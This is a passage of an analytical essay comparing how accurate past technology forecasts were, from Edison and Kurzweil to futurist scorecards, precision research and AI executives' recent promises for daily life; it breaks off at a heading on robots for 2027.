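Karnofsky used the writers' record to defend long-range forecasts about advanced AI. He argued that if writers could get nearly half their off-the-cuff predictions right, forecasters who spend thousands of hours weighing evidence are worth listening to. Luu replied that effort doesn't help if the answer depends on one guessed number. He also accused Karnofsky of "rounding up" the evidence in the direction he favoured, the same fault Luu had found in the futurists.

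Some of their disagreement is about grading. If near misses count as wrong, the three writers' combined score falls from 44% to 37%. Luu would also exclude many of the predictions that Arb marked as right, because he thinks they ruled out too little or weren't predictions at all. In one, the writer only asks whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting.

Luu is less convincing about Armstrong's survey of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. In that survey, 12% of the volunteers' ratings were "true". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each of the 105 statements and found that only three came closest to "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, because a few dissenting volunteers can move a statement away from either end. Averaging also left only 32 statements (30%) closest to "false", although just over half of the individual ratings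 were "false".

Kurzweil is the only forecaster whose record both Luu and Armstrong discuss, so his scores give the best idea of how much the grading matters. Luu gave him 7%, while Armstrong's main groups of volunteers gave him between 24% and 42%. That difference of 17 to 35 points is about half to all of the gap between the three writers (44%) and Luu's best futurist (10%). Some of the difference in Kurzweil's scores comes from the choice of predictions, because Luu used a Wikipedia list that drew on several decades of them.

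The choice of forecasters also matters. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above his futurists under stricter rules. They may have had better judgement or benefited from making vaguer, undated claims. Separating these explanations would require the same judges to grade both groups by the same rules, which neither Luu nor Karnofsky did. Grading and wording seem to account for most of the gap, and the choice of forecasters for a smaller part.

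### Computers were easier to forecast than most things

Comparisons within one collection are more reliable, because the same judges and rules apply to every forecast. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel graded these forecasts after the century ended.

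Muehlhauser describes how eight experts separately rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower and were counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

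Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. A Bell Labs summary of the work, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), lists nine fields, including transport, health, the environment and lifestyle. The 100 forecasts averaged only 11 per field, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between computing and the other fields is still large.

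Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive on time. In fact 45% did, which made them far more overconfident than untrained people, who are right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general knowledge question. Muehlhauser rejected a milder reading of their words because they separately listed 25 innovations that they considered roughly even bets.

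Mullins graded 32 other forecasts from the same book, and 12 (38%) succeeded. Her result is close to Albright's, even though she checked forecasts against documents and allowed a fixed margin for dates, while Albright relied on a panel's opinions.

Albright thought computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities had been rising and its costs falling steadily, a trend already visible in 1967. The trend continued for the rest of the century, which Kahn and Wiener couldn't have been sure of. In 1999 Kurzweil relied on the same trend and overestimated the computing power of 2019 by a factor of 300. Luu says that by 1999 university courses were already teaching why processors would struggle to keep getting faster at the old rate. Forecasters can rely on a steady trend while it lasts, but they can't tell from the trend alone when it will end.

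Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers did better than most. They studied about 300 technology forecasts, in a project that included Mullins. More surprisingly, forecasts about robots and autonomous machines also did better, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their sample ended before executives began promising driverless cars for everyone, and those promises would probably have lowered that category's score.

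Mullins's 2018 study scored forecasts from 16 reports by governments, industry groups and think tanks. About 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 41% of those about population and only 18% of those about the economy. Many claims about daily life depend on wages, prices and employment, so they are partly economic forecasts, which have proved especially difficult. But about half of the economic forecasts came from imagined scenarios, a relatively unsuccessful method, which may explain part of their low success rate.

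### Does a longer horizon make forecasts worse?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future. Of the nine features they tested, only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Volunteers who scored Kurzweil's predictions likewise rated his claims about 2009 more highly than those about 2019.

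Mullins found no such decline in accuracy over longer periods in 2018. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. She had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so she couldn't have detected a decline within the first decade, though there may well be one. Luu cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' forecasts about politics and economics approached chance after about five years.

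Mullins's scoring rule could also hide a decline in foresight beyond ten years, because it allows a wider margin for longer forecasts. A 30-year forecast gets a 19-year window. By her method, a blind guess would succeed 32% of the time at 30 years and 12% at ten. The ten-year forecasts therefore came true almost three times as often as guesses, while those longer than 20 years did only slightly better than a 30-year guess. Muehlhauser's doubts about this baseline apply to both horizons, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the longer forecasts contained less foresight.

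Comparing horizons across different collections can give misleading results. As of July 2026, State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counted 31 hits, eight partial hits and 20 misses among 59 forecasts from its 2018 to 2024 editions. Counting only full hits, that is a 53% success rate at a horizon of one year, only nine points better than Asimov managed at 30 years or more. The State of AI Report says it deliberately chooses unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be uninformative. It also grades its own forecasts, and most are about companies and test results, so the total is weak evidence about visions of daily life.

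The forecasting method also affects timing. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts using numerical data were the most accurate, although more of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. They concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen, and that numerical methods are best for predicting when.

Mullins's later data support only the part about timing. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. Experts were also worse at judging whether an event would happen at all. With a few extreme cases excluded, 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted had happened by the time she checked, compared with 52 of the 78 predicted from numerical trends. But almost all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, so these results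 may reflect that report more than experts in general.

### What knowledge helps with

Luu noticed that the futurists with poor records usually applied one big idea, such as accelerating progress, to subjects they understood only superficially. His list from Wikipedia contained nobody with a good record, so he added several such people from memory for comparison.

One of them was Steve Yegge, a software engineer who made nine checkable predictions in 2004, mostly about his own industry over the next five to ten years. Luu scored them at four and a half out of nine under the rules he had used for the futurists. Counting predictions that were roughly right would raise the score to seven or eight.

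The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his public bets. He mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim, then bets against it. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. Like Brooks, he is a good guide to what won't happen soon, but his bets don't show what the future will look like.

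The most interesting of Luu's examples are internal Microsoft memos from the early and mid-1990s, which became public through the court case against the company. They include Nathan Myhrvold's "Road Kill on the Information Highway" (1993) and Gates's "The Internet Tidal Wave" (1995). The executives foresaw that the web browser could become a platform on which other companies would build software, as they were already doing on Windows, and that this platform would matter more than any operating system. They also saw how Microsoft could lose control of it, which happened.

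Luu couldn't score the memos as he had scored the futurists, because the memos gave no clear dates. He judged their general picture instead and rated them about as highly as Yegge's predictions under the generous rules, but found them more impressive because they covered much more. Yet only four of the 13 claims scored from *The Road Ahead*, which Gates and Myhrvold wrote in the same period, had come true by the book's own deadline. Gates and Myhrvold therefore look much better when a reader judges their overall picture than when a scorer checks separate claims against a date. The memos also dealt mainly with software and competitors, which the two men knew best, while the book extended to florists, cities and family life.

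Luu attributes the better records to deep knowledge of the subject and a habit of examining mistakes. The Microsoft executives knew enough to reason about how particular technologies would affect each other. In the memos, they criticised themselves for failing to see that poor compatibility with older software would doom some of their own products, and Yegge thought Luu had graded him too generously. Kurzweil, by contrast, kept using the same method after most of his claims had failed.

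Luu admits that choosing the successful forecasters from memory could bias the comparison. His partial answer for Yegge is that Yegge's predictions stayed accurate after Luu first noticed them. That answer is weaker for Microsoft, since people read its old memos partly because the company won. A fair test would also include memos from the companies it defeated, whose executives may have understood their industry just as well.

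Despite its deep knowledge, AT&T was wrong by decades about when people would want video calls. Microsoft executives made similar mistakes, even though they had better information than almost anyone outside the industry. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. More than half of the smartphones in use in the United States are now iPhones.

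## Whether vague or specific visions have been the better guide

Edison's undated vision of the electric home did better than his dated vision of schools without books. AT&T's "You Will" advertisements, which gave no dates or numbers, did better than its sales forecasts for the Picturephone. Both pairs suggest that vague visions are the better guide, but that conclusion combines three separate questions: whether specific claims come true less often than vague ones, whether forecasters who give details are more reliable, and which kind of claim helps a reader more. A specific claim can be less likely to come true than a vague one and still be more useful.

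### Why each added detail lowers the odds

A prediction that people will send faxes from the beach can't be more probable than a prediction that they will send messages from the beach, because every future that fulfills the first also fulfills the second. Naming AT&T as the supplier rules out more futures, and so does setting a deadline of 2000. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen is never higher than the probability of either one alone.

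*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people, including professional forecasters, often break this rule. In July 1982 the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, adds that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

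The invasion made the story more convincing because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman think that people start from how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and don't allow enough for the chance that it won't. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had one. The share fell to 29% when the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, which removed the link between them.

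Builders' visions are full of details that make a prediction easier to picture without making it more likely. Bel Geddes described a truck leaving at 5:15 with a load of oysters and crossing the country in a day. The cargo and the departure time help readers imagine the trip, but they give no reason to think that a truck could make it. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be built into rings, earrings and other ornaments. IEEE Spectrum points out that nobody would have disagreed if he had stopped at sizes and shapes.

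Under the conjunction rule, a specific claim can't be more likely than a looser version of the same claim, but it can be more likely than a vague claim about something else. An astronomer who predicts the minute of an eclipse in 2040 is more likely to be right than a neighbour who expects a wet spring.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 44 students at the University of Chicago 42 general knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight, and let them choose how precisely to answer. A student could mark a century, a decade or an exact year. If the students had given all their best guesses at the finest level, 5% would have been right, against 67% at the second-coarsest level. But they gave an exact year mostly when they knew it, so the answers they chose to give at the finest level were right 56% of the time, compared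 with 51% at the second-coarsest level.

So in practice, specific claims aren't always wrong more often than vague ones. It depends on whether forecasters, like the students, give details only on subjects they know.

### Does precision mark a reliable forecaster?

Other research suggests that people are less careful about when they give details. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little, even though they were free to answer more broadly. Some avoided this by answering "don't know" when that was an option, but a company selling a new product can hardly tell the public that it doesn't know when the product will be useful.

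One drawback of vague wording is that it protects poor forecasters. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that it almost did, or that it eventually will. Kurzweil has already said that if he loses his bet on the Turing test, a machine will still pass it eventually.

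Readers can also badly misunderstand a vague forecast. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The American military chiefs privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

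Tetlock and his co-authors recommend forecasting tournaments, in which everyone gives numerical probabilities for the same questions and organisers score them publicly. They report that forecasters in one such tournament, sponsored by American intelligence agencies, were barely overconfident, much like weather forecasters. In an earlier study, by contrast, Tetlock had to promise experts anonymity before they would let him score them. Tetlock's own team won the tournament, so he isn't a neutral judge of the method, but his point about accountability doesn't depend on who won.

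Friedman and colleagues used the same contest to test whether precise probabilities contain real information. They rounded 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people to match the vaguer terms that intelligence analysts use, then checked how much accuracy the forecasts lost. They scored each forecast by the squared gap between it and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Rounding every forecast to 25% or 75%, roughly what an analyst does by writing "we judge that", made the average score 31% worse. Rounding to three levels, for low, medium and high confidence, made it 12% worse, and rounding to seven equal levels made it only about 2% worse.

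Rounding to two levels hurt the best forecasters far more, making the average score of the top 2% more than six times as bad. This is partly arithmetic, because rounding a correct forecast of 98% to 75% worsens its score from 0.0004 to 0.0625. But the loss also shows that these people could tell a 98% chance from a 75% chance, which vague words would have hidden.

This is good evidence that a careful forecaster should give a number, but much weaker evidence that a forecaster who gives precise numbers is careful. Friedman and colleagues expected that people who habitually avoided round numbers, writing 37% instead of 40%, would lose more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. They found no such pattern after accounting for skill and practice, so the habit of giving precise numbers did not show that a forecaster could use that precision well.

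The contest also provides little evidence about visions of daily life. Its forecasters looked 76 days ahead on average, and Friedman and colleagues warn that the data can't show whether precision helps in forecasts several years ahead. Every question had to be clear enough for a judge to settle, so the study compares precise and rough probabilities for the same clear claim. Builders seldom give probabilities, and their visions vary instead in how detailed the claim is.

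Luu evaluated famous futurists over longer horizons and found John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, and Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), mostly too vague to score. Naisbitt drew his trends from newspapers, and Luu thought his general picture, such as the move from an industrial to an information society, was closer to the truth than those of the other futurists. The one concrete prediction Luu found in the part he read was wrong. Luu also cautions that making a vague prediction sound roughly right is much easier than getting a precise one right.

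Toffler was also vague, which may have spared him a low score, but his general picture was still a poor guide. In Luu's view, he tended to call a trend important just as it was about to stop. He traced the speed of travel from 100 mph in the 1880s to 18,000 mph in orbit and invited readers to imagine the next step, yet airliners fly no faster now than when he wrote.

### Which kind of claim helps a reader more

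A vague forecast is more likely to be right than a specific one, but it tells the listener less. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one of the paper's studies, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Although the researchers told them that the true number was 159, which only the broad estimate included, 90% preferred the narrow one.

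That preference was sensible. The middle of the narrow range, 145, misses by 14, while the middle of the broad range, 175, misses by 16. Someone ordering flags or chairs would have done about as well or better with the narrow range, even though it was wrong, and would have known roughly how many to order.

But the same preference gives forecasters a reason to be too precise. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward a forecast for being informative as soon as they hear it, but can't reward its accuracy until the outcome is known. Builders who name a year are in the same position.

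The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern use the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness to defend people who give overprecise answers. Someone asked who will win an election may name one candidate without being at all sure, because that is a more useful guess than naming two. A builder's date for a product could be a guess of this kind, but then builders' dates should be too early about as often as too late. Almost all the dates that builders gave for their own products were too early, which looks more like optimism than an honest attempt to be informative.

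In a hypothetical comparison, a cautious forecaster makes ten claims so safe that chance alone would get eight right on average, and nine come true. A bold forecaster makes ten claims so risky that chance would get only 0.5 right on average, and three come true. Their success rates are 90% and 30%.

A forecaster who gets three of ten bold claims right has told readers more than one who gets nine of ten safe claims right. If each safe claim had an independent 80% chance of coming true, a person with no insight would get nine or ten right 38% of the time, so the cautious record could easily be luck. If each bold claim had an independent 5% chance, a person with no insight would get three or more right only about 1% of the time. At odds based on those chances, a winning $1 bet would pay back $1.25 on a safe claim and $20 on a bold one. Betting $1 on every claim would then return $11.25 for the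 cautious forecaster and $60 for the bold one.

A cautious forecaster is more useful than a bold one when failure is expensive and there is only one bet to make. A couple buying a house three hours from the office need to be nearly certain that they can keep working from home. A bold forecaster can raise their estimate of something from 5% to 30%, which is a large change, but a 30% chance is too low to justify buying the house. A cautious forecaster can cut the risk of a costly mistake from 20% to 10%. The bold forecaster is more useful to an investor with money in ten small companies, because one success can pay for several failures.

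Bryan Caplan has a perfect record on safe bets, while Steve Yegge got 50% of his bolder predictions right. Luu thinks Caplan's bets are useful to someone who knows nothing about the subject, because that person can assume Caplan has picked the safe side. How much people learn from his bets depends on what they believed beforehand. Those who bet against him, mostly at even odds, had a lot to learn from losing, but anyone who already thought their claims were far-fetched learned little.

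There is no figure for how well chance would do on real visions, including Kurzweil's. To get one for future forecasts, one reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested asking ordinary people which predictions they agree with when a forecaster publishes, then comparing their accuracy with the forecaster's ten years later. Another reader, while in high school, had marked in the margins of Kurzweil's 1999 book which predictions seemed right, and hoped to find the copy.

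Some vague claims are useless by any measure. In 2005 Kurzweil said that by 2010 "computers will disappear" into clothing and the surroundings. IEEE Spectrum argued that the claim was false if read literally. If it meant only that people would carry small devices that do a computer's work, it was already true in 2005, since smartphones were on sale and some of his audience probably had one.

Another advantage of a specific claim is that a reader can make it vaguer. Someone who distrusted Gates's date and price for the wallet-sized computer could ignore both and keep the idea of the device. Readers of a vague claim can't fill in the missing details. A young laundress who read Edison's interview in 1912 could not have worked out whether her trade would last another five years or another 50.

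It is hard to know how much to loosen a date, however. Brin allowed five years for driverless rides, which took eight. Kurzweil allowed ten years for translating telephones, which took 25, and GM allowed 21 years for cars that steer themselves on motorways, which took 78. In 1968 AT&T's chairman gave the Picturephone ten years, but video calls in general took more than 40. The actual waits ranged from 1.6 to more than four times the promised ones, so no single multiplier would have corrected them all, and these are only the promises that eventually came true.

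Ordinary people are also bad at judging how far to widen a range. When Yaniv and Foster asked students for ranges they were 95% sure of, the ranges contained the truth only 43% of the time. The typical student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Very large errors were still rare: in the study with centuries, decades and years, fewer than one answer in 50 missed by more than ten times the width of the stated range. Edison's 1913 forecast that schools would change completely "inside of ten years" missed by more than that, because pupils still use textbooks 108 years after 1918, the middle of his range.

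### The six cases compared

The table divides the six cases into eight visions, because Edison and AT&T each had two very different ones. A function is something people would be able to do, such as see the person they are calling. A device is the particular machine or road that would let them do it. A dash means the builder gave no detail of that kind, or none that mattered. "Late" means a claim came true well after the date the builder gave.

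| Vision | Function | Device | Number | Date | Price | Supplier | Behaviour | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, electric home | Right | – | – | – | – | – | Right | Mostly right |
| Edison, school film | Mixed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| GM, Futurama | Mixed | Wrong | Mixed | Mostly wrong | – | – | Right | Wrong |
| AT&T, Picturephone | Late | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
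| AT&T, "You Will" | Mostly right | Mixed | – | – | – | Wrong | Right | – |
| Gates, *The Road Ahead* | Mostly right | Mixed | – | Mostly wrong | Right | Mostly wrong | Mixed | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2009 and 2019 | Mixed | Mostly wrong | Mixed | Mostly wrong | Mixed | – | Mostly wrong | Mixed |
| Driverless cars | Late | Wrong | Wrong | Mostly wrong | – | Mixed | Wrong | Mixed |

Another reader would change some of these verdicts. AT&T, for example, never directly forecast a price for the Picturephone, but its revenue forecast implied one, and people now make video calls for almost nothing.

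The amount of detail in a vision affected how accurate it proved. The two most detailed, Edison's school film and the Picturephone, did worst, while the two least detailed, Edison's electric home and the "You Will" advertisements, did best. This is expected, because adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more likely to be true (the conjunction rule).

The kind of detail in a vision seems to matter more than how specific the vision is. The predicted functions were right, late or mixed in all eight visions, while all six visions with dates got them wrong or mostly wrong. No vision was fully right about its devices, and only one of the five that named suppliers was even partly right about them. Comparing different details within one vision is fairer than comparing visions, because the builder and the technology are the same. In each of the six visions with a date, the function was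 more accurate than the date.

Vagueness alone doesn't explain why predicted functions did much better than predicted effects. A claim that people will see each other on the telephone has no deadline in this table, so it had until 2026 to come true, but most of the effects had no number attached either. GM's promise to eliminate congestion and Gates's suggestion that cities "may be downsized" in the longer run were at least as loose as any function in the table. Gates's description of the wallet PC was very specific, down to its size, its price and the questions it would answer, and nearly all of it came true.

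Predictions of functions probably do better because they come true whoever supplies the function, which is also why Gates was right about the pocket computer but wrong about its maker. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that people who think in scenarios tend to underestimate the chance of outcomes like this, which can happen in many individually unlikely ways, and overestimate the chance of those that need a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. Predicting a date for a particular company's product involves such a sequence, because by that date engineers have to finish, the price has to fall far enough, and customers have to buy.

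Effects such as less traffic depend on how people change their behavior once a technology arrives. People drive more when roads are empty, and families wash more clothes when washing is easy. Builders seldom included these responses in their forecasts, even when, like Bel Geddes, they understood them.

### Details that don't fit

Prices only partly fit the pattern. Gates was right that the best pocket computers would cost $1,000 or more, and Kurzweil was right about how much computing $1,000 would buy in 2009. Both men were extending a decades-long fall in costs, which also helps explain why computing was the most accurate field in Albright. Edison's eight dollars a week and AT&T's monthly fee were prices the sellers hoped buyers would pay. A forecast of falling costs therefore deserves more trust than a forecast of what people will spend, although Kurzweil's figure for 2019 shows that a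 cost trend can slow down.

Numerical forecasts also had mixed results. The traffic forecast that Bel Geddes quoted was nearly right, but GM's forecast of the number of cars, perhaps influenced by the Depression, was far too low.

Google is the exception among suppliers, because Brin's own company was the first to offer driverless rides to the public. It had cars on public roads in 2012, several years ahead of most rivals. But AT&T also had a long lead in video calling and lost it, so an early lead can't fully explain Google's success.

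Three of the predicted effects came true. Women's work at home fell after Edison's forecast, driverless taxis have caused far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Kurzweil was right that databases would store practically every move people made. The first two effects follow closely from what the machines do. A washing machine takes over the wringing, and a car that brakes in time avoids a crash whether or not anyone else changes their habits. The third did not require the public to change its attitudes, since companies had a commercial reason to collect the data.

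Predictions about behaviour have the most mixed record. GM correctly expected people to drive more and move out of the cities, while Zimmer wrongly expected them to give up their cars. GM, Edison (on the home) and the makers of the "You Will" advertisements predicted that people would do more of what they already wanted to do, or do the same things with less effort. The predictions of Edison (on schools), Molnar and Zimmer depended on people abandoning something that still worked (textbooks, voice calls and their own cars, respectively).

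Some predicted functions have also failed to arrive. Nobody has built the booth Kurzweil predicted for convincingly simulating touch, and medicine has not entirely mastered cancer, though Edison said it would. Nobody could demonstrate either one when it was predicted. AT&T, by contrast, had demonstrated a two-way video call in 1930, and Google's cars were already driving themselves when Brin spoke. But GM's 1939 prediction that cars would keep a safe distance by themselves came true without an earlier demonstration. GM had no such car to show visitors at the time, and American drivers could buy one about 60 years later.

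## What AI developers now promise for daily life, and which claims can already be checked

Since 2024 the heads of the leading AI companies have published visions of daily life, and the dates set for some of their claims have already arrived. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote mostly about health in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attached years to several predictions in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", an AI that works for one person and is more capable than any human. He described it briefly in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) and at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing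 a humanoid robot called Optimus, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have made most of their predictions in interviews.

All five build AI and have products to sell. Amodei says this is one reason he had previously said little about AI's benefits, since AI companies that praise it can "come off like propagandists".

### The claims and their conditions

Amodei predicts what will happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sets no date for his vision, and thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

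His central claim is that such a system would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into those five to ten years. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so he thinks that skill limits how often they happen and that millions of AI scientists could make them ten times as often. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase, because cells take time to grow and some experiments can't start until others finish.

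Altman used calendar years instead. He wrote that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, that systems that find new insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. In an earlier post he had promised personal assistants, customised education and help with healthcare. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*, he also predicted superintelligence "in a few thousand days" in that post, and 3,000 days after it would be late 2032. His newest vision has fewer dates. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promise "everyone on Earth" a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence) and compare it to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s.

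Musk's vision depends on robots. According to Fortune (2026), he told an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, and compared working to growing vegetables in the backyard when the shop sells them. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that everyone on Earth would have a humanoid robot and want one, to watch the children or look after elderly parents, "assuming it's very safe".

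Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI could help to end disease, "maybe within the next decade or so".

| Subject | Claim | Kind | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Cancer deaths and cases fall by 95% or more (Amodei) | Effect | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Everything goes right |
| Health | Most mental illness can be cured (Amodei) | Capability | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Everything goes right |
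| Health | The human lifespan doubles to 150 (Amodei) | Effect | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Everything goes right |
| Health | AI helps to end disease (Hassabis) | Effect | "Maybe" about 2035 | None given |
| School | Everyone has a tutor with "a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience" (Meta) | Adoption | None | Free or affordable access |
| Work | Work is optional (Musk) | Effect | 2035 to 2045 | Millions of working robots |
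| Work | Whole classes of jobs go, and people find new things to do (Altman) | Effect | None | History is a guide |
| Work | "More employment over time rather than less" (Meta) | Effect | None | Everyone has superintelligence, not only companies |
| Home | Humanoid robots that do almost anything asked are on sale to the public (Musk) | Capability and adoption | End of 2027 | High reliability and safety |
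| Home | Everyone on Earth has a humanoid robot (Musk) | Adoption | None | Robots are very safe |
| Home | Everyone has an agent that manages home, health and money day and night (Meta) | Adoption and use | None | Strong privacy |
| Free time | The agent frees time for things people enjoy (Meta) | Effect | None | None given |
| Free time | Less time in productivity software, more creating and connecting (Meta) | Use | None | Trends continue |
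| Free time | Smart glasses become people's main computing devices (Meta) | Adoption | None | None given |
| Free time | People still love their families, play games and swim in lakes (Altman) | Use | 2030s | None given |

Only four of these 15 claims have a calendar date, including the prediction that people will still swim in lakes. Eight have no date. The other three have dates that depend on when powerful AI arrives, so they can't be scored until people agree that it has arrived.

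### Where the builders stop giving details

Amodei is very specific about diseases because he has worked in biology and neuroscience and thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one, even though his list "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He is vague about jobs, and admits to "a lack of clear answers" on how people will earn a living once AI can do most work cheaply. He argues that societies settle such questions slowly and without a plan, and that a hunter-gatherer couldn't have guessed how an industrial economy would feed people. He mentions a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, but suspects it would be only a small part of a solution.

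That is a fair reason to be vague, but the account leaves out the part of the future that would worry most readers. Altman also expects a new social contract to emerge gradually, without saying what it would contain. Musk has promised a "universal high income" without explaining who would pay for it. He predicted that work could be optional in ten years, then told the Davos audience two months later that he didn't know what would happen by then.

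Zuckerberg's reason is different. In the 2026 letter he argues that there is no single answer to what makes a good life, so people should direct their own AI. This explains why he doesn't say how people will spend their time, but not why he gives no dates for his agent, tutor and creative tools, since Meta is building them and presumably has a schedule.

Amodei thinks people could do without jobs because meaning comes mostly from relationships, not economic labour. The economist Anton Korinek agrees that relationships matter most, but told Fortune that most relationships currently come from work. If he is right, a society that pays everyone not to work would still have to replace work as a place where people meet.

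### Altman's claims for 2025 and 2026

Altman's claim about 2025 was true but easy to make. When he made it in June of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI had already released agents that could write, run and correct software, so he was mostly describing the present. Arb's scorers would probably have given it a 1 for difficulty.

It was less clear whether the agents were helping anyone yet. In early 2025, the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Altman's remark that programming would "never be the same" has also held up. But for a few months, the agents could do what had been claimed without speeding up programmers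 as expected, at least in this trial.

The claim about 2026 was harder, and it came true in a much stronger form than he had stated. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as many kinds of scheduling. The result implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as finding an exact solution. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the construction completely new. He also describes an OpenAI proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, and an AI-generated way of multiplying large numbers in slightly fewer steps than mathematicians had thought possible.

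Three weeks later OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that the time needed to solve a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that a computer had checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, and an internal Claude model had found the core idea without human input. Two companies' systems reached the same result, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

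Still, the prediction was arguably easy to meet. In May 2025, a month before Altman's post, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. If that counts as a novel insight, Altman's claim was true before he made it. His wording was loose enough to cover both a small success and an enormous one, so nobody who had read only his sentence would have expected the results of that October.

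None of these proofs has changed daily life so far. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for instance, is about how running time grows for very large problems, and doesn't by itself speed up the calculations companies run today.

Musk said at Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and by 2027 at the latest. AI's results in mathematics make this look more likely than it did in January, but he named no test for it. AI can settle famous conjectures but can't yet clean a kitchen without help, so it is smarter than any human only by some measures.

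### Robots for 2027

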